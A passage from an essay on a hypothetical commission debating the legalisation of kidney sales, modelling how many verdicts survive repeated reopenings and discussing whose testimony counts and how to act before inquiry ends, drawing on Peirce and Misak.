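|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4 of 12 | – |
| 2 | Testimony from 40 sellers | 9 of 12 | – |
| 3 | New judges and debaters | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 4 | Results of the trial, and new judges | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The commission has little reason to think that either answer to the general question would hold up. The large shift in the second round came from evidence missing from the first. The difference between seven and six is too small to mean anything with so few judges. The narrower claim has done better, but its second success adds little because the trial excluded lenders and so produced no new evidence about what happens when they are involved.

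### How many verdicts would survive

The narrower claim has survived one reopening, and the commission might ask how many it would have to survive before people could regard it as settled. Suppose the commission keeps a record of its verdicts on many questions. Let *c*ₖ be the chance that the *k*th reopening overturns a verdict that has survived all the earlier ones. The share of verdicts still standing after *n* reopenings is:

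*S*ₙ = (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂) … (1 − *c*ₙ)

If *c*ₖ = 0.15/*k*, the chance of losing is 15 per cent at the first reopening, 7.5 per cent at the second, 5 per cent at the third, and so on. After five reopenings:

*S*₅ = 0.85 × 0.925 × 0.95 × 0.9625 × 0.97 ≈ 0.70

If *c*ₖ = 0.15/*k*², the first chance is the same, but later ones shrink faster, and *S*₅ is about 0.79. The difference becomes much larger with more reopenings.

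| Reopenings | Still standing if *c*ₖ = 0.15/*k* (%) | Still standing if *c*ₖ = 0.15/*k*² (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 5 | 70 | 79 |
| 10 | 63 | 78 |
| 100 | 45 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 77 |
| Without end | 0 | 77 |

In both cases the chance of losing falls towards zero, but only in the second do any verdicts last for ever. The reason is that the chances have a finite sum in the second case and not in the first. Since 1 − *c* is never more than e⁻ᶜ, the share still standing can never be more than:

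e^−(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

With 0.15/*k*, the sum in the exponent grows without limit, because the the series 1/*k* does. In that series, 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms also add up to more than 1/2, so do the next eight, and so on. The share still standing therefore falls to zero.

If a verdict's chance of losing at its *k*th reopening is 0.15/*k*², these chances add up to 0.15 × π²/6, or about 0.25. The chance that it ever loses is at most this sum, so at least 75 per cent of verdicts last. The exact share is sin(π√0.15)/(π√0.15), or about 77 per cent.

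No finite record can show which case applies. Suppose the commission somehow knows that the chance of reversal at the *k*th reopening is exactly 0.15/*k* for the first five reopenings. If later reopenings follow the same formula, no verdict will last for ever. If the chance is 0.15/*k*² from the sixth reopening onwards, 68 per cent of verdicts will. The first five reopenings are the same in both cases, and the formula could also change after any longer record.

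These figures count a verdict as lost the first time a reopening overturns it, but a later reopening may restore it. A claim can be true on the end-of-inquiry account even if several verdicts go against it before one in its favour lasts. Suppose the *k*th reopening has a 0.15/*k* chance of reversing the current verdict, regardless of what happened before. After five reopenings, about 73 per cent of questions will have their original verdict, including 70 per cent that never lost it and between 3 and 4 per cent that lost and regained it. In this model the reversals never stop for good, although a question will average only about one in its first 1,000 reopenings. If the chance is 0.15/*k*² instead, the reversals will almost certainly stop eventually for every question.

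Weak challengers can make any verdict look stable. If only one reopening in ten has a challenger able to find what is wrong with a verdict, the chance of losing at the first reopening falls from 15 to 1.5 per cent. If the chance of losing at the *k*th reopening is 0.015/*k*, 97 per cent of verdicts survive five reopenings, although they have the same faults. The rate at which verdicts are overturned may also fall over time because challengers get bored and repeat old arguments. The commission should therefore publish the share of planted mistakes its challengers find next to the share of verdicts they overturn.

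### Whose experience counts?

The conditions depend on moral judgements. To hear from the people affected by kidney sales, the commission must decide who counts as affected. A legal market might affect a lender who loses a way to recover debts, or a religious person who thinks such a market degrades the human body. A test that changes only irrelevant details requires someone to decide which details are irrelevant, and the dispute is partly about whether a seller's poverty matters.

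Methods without an answer key have the same difficulty. Nearly three-quarters of the experts behind *MoReBench* were men, and more than 70 per cent were from the United States or Britain, so its criteria may reflect what such people tend to notice. Libert and colleagues' framework rules out any option that everyone thinks is worse than another, and they describe this rule as its one normative commitment.

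Misak's argument gives a reason to start with a wide range of witnesses, whether or not they all deserve sympathy. The lender should testify because he may know something that would change the verdict. But a judge can't use the argument to decide how much the lender's lost income matters, and the objection is correct on that point.

The commission can at least test how much the verdict depends on its choice of witnesses by running the debate with several lists and comparing the results. If the verdicts are all the same, the dispute about whom to include makes no difference to this question. If the verdict changes when religious opponents testify, the commission should say so and hold a separate debate about whether their testimony is relevant. That debate will need witnesses too, so there is no neutral starting point. Peirce did not think inquiry needed one, since people have to start from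 the beliefs they already hold. This will not satisfy someone who is certain from the start that some people's experience should never count.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Some decisions cannot wait for inquiry to end, because patients die while a commission collects testimony and the inquiry could always be reopened. Peirce answered that people can act on a belief while accepting that later inquiry may overturn it.

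The survival figures suggest that even a little further inquiry can help. If a verdict's chance of losing at its *k*th reopening is 0.15/*k*, half of the verdicts that lose within five reopenings lose at the first. If the chance is 0.15/*k*², 72 per cent do. A legislature with time for only one reopening could therefore catch many of the verdicts that would lose within five, as long as it found strong challengers.

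Holding a belief fallibly also affects how a legislature should act on it. Once a kidney market exists, hospitals and sellers will come to depend on the income and may resist any change. A law that expires after five years unless the legislature renews it would force a review. But changing the law later cannot return a seller's kidney or bring back a patient who died under a ban. Peirce gives the legislature a reason to act before it is certain, but it must still decide which of these losses to risk, using moral beliefs that may be wrong.
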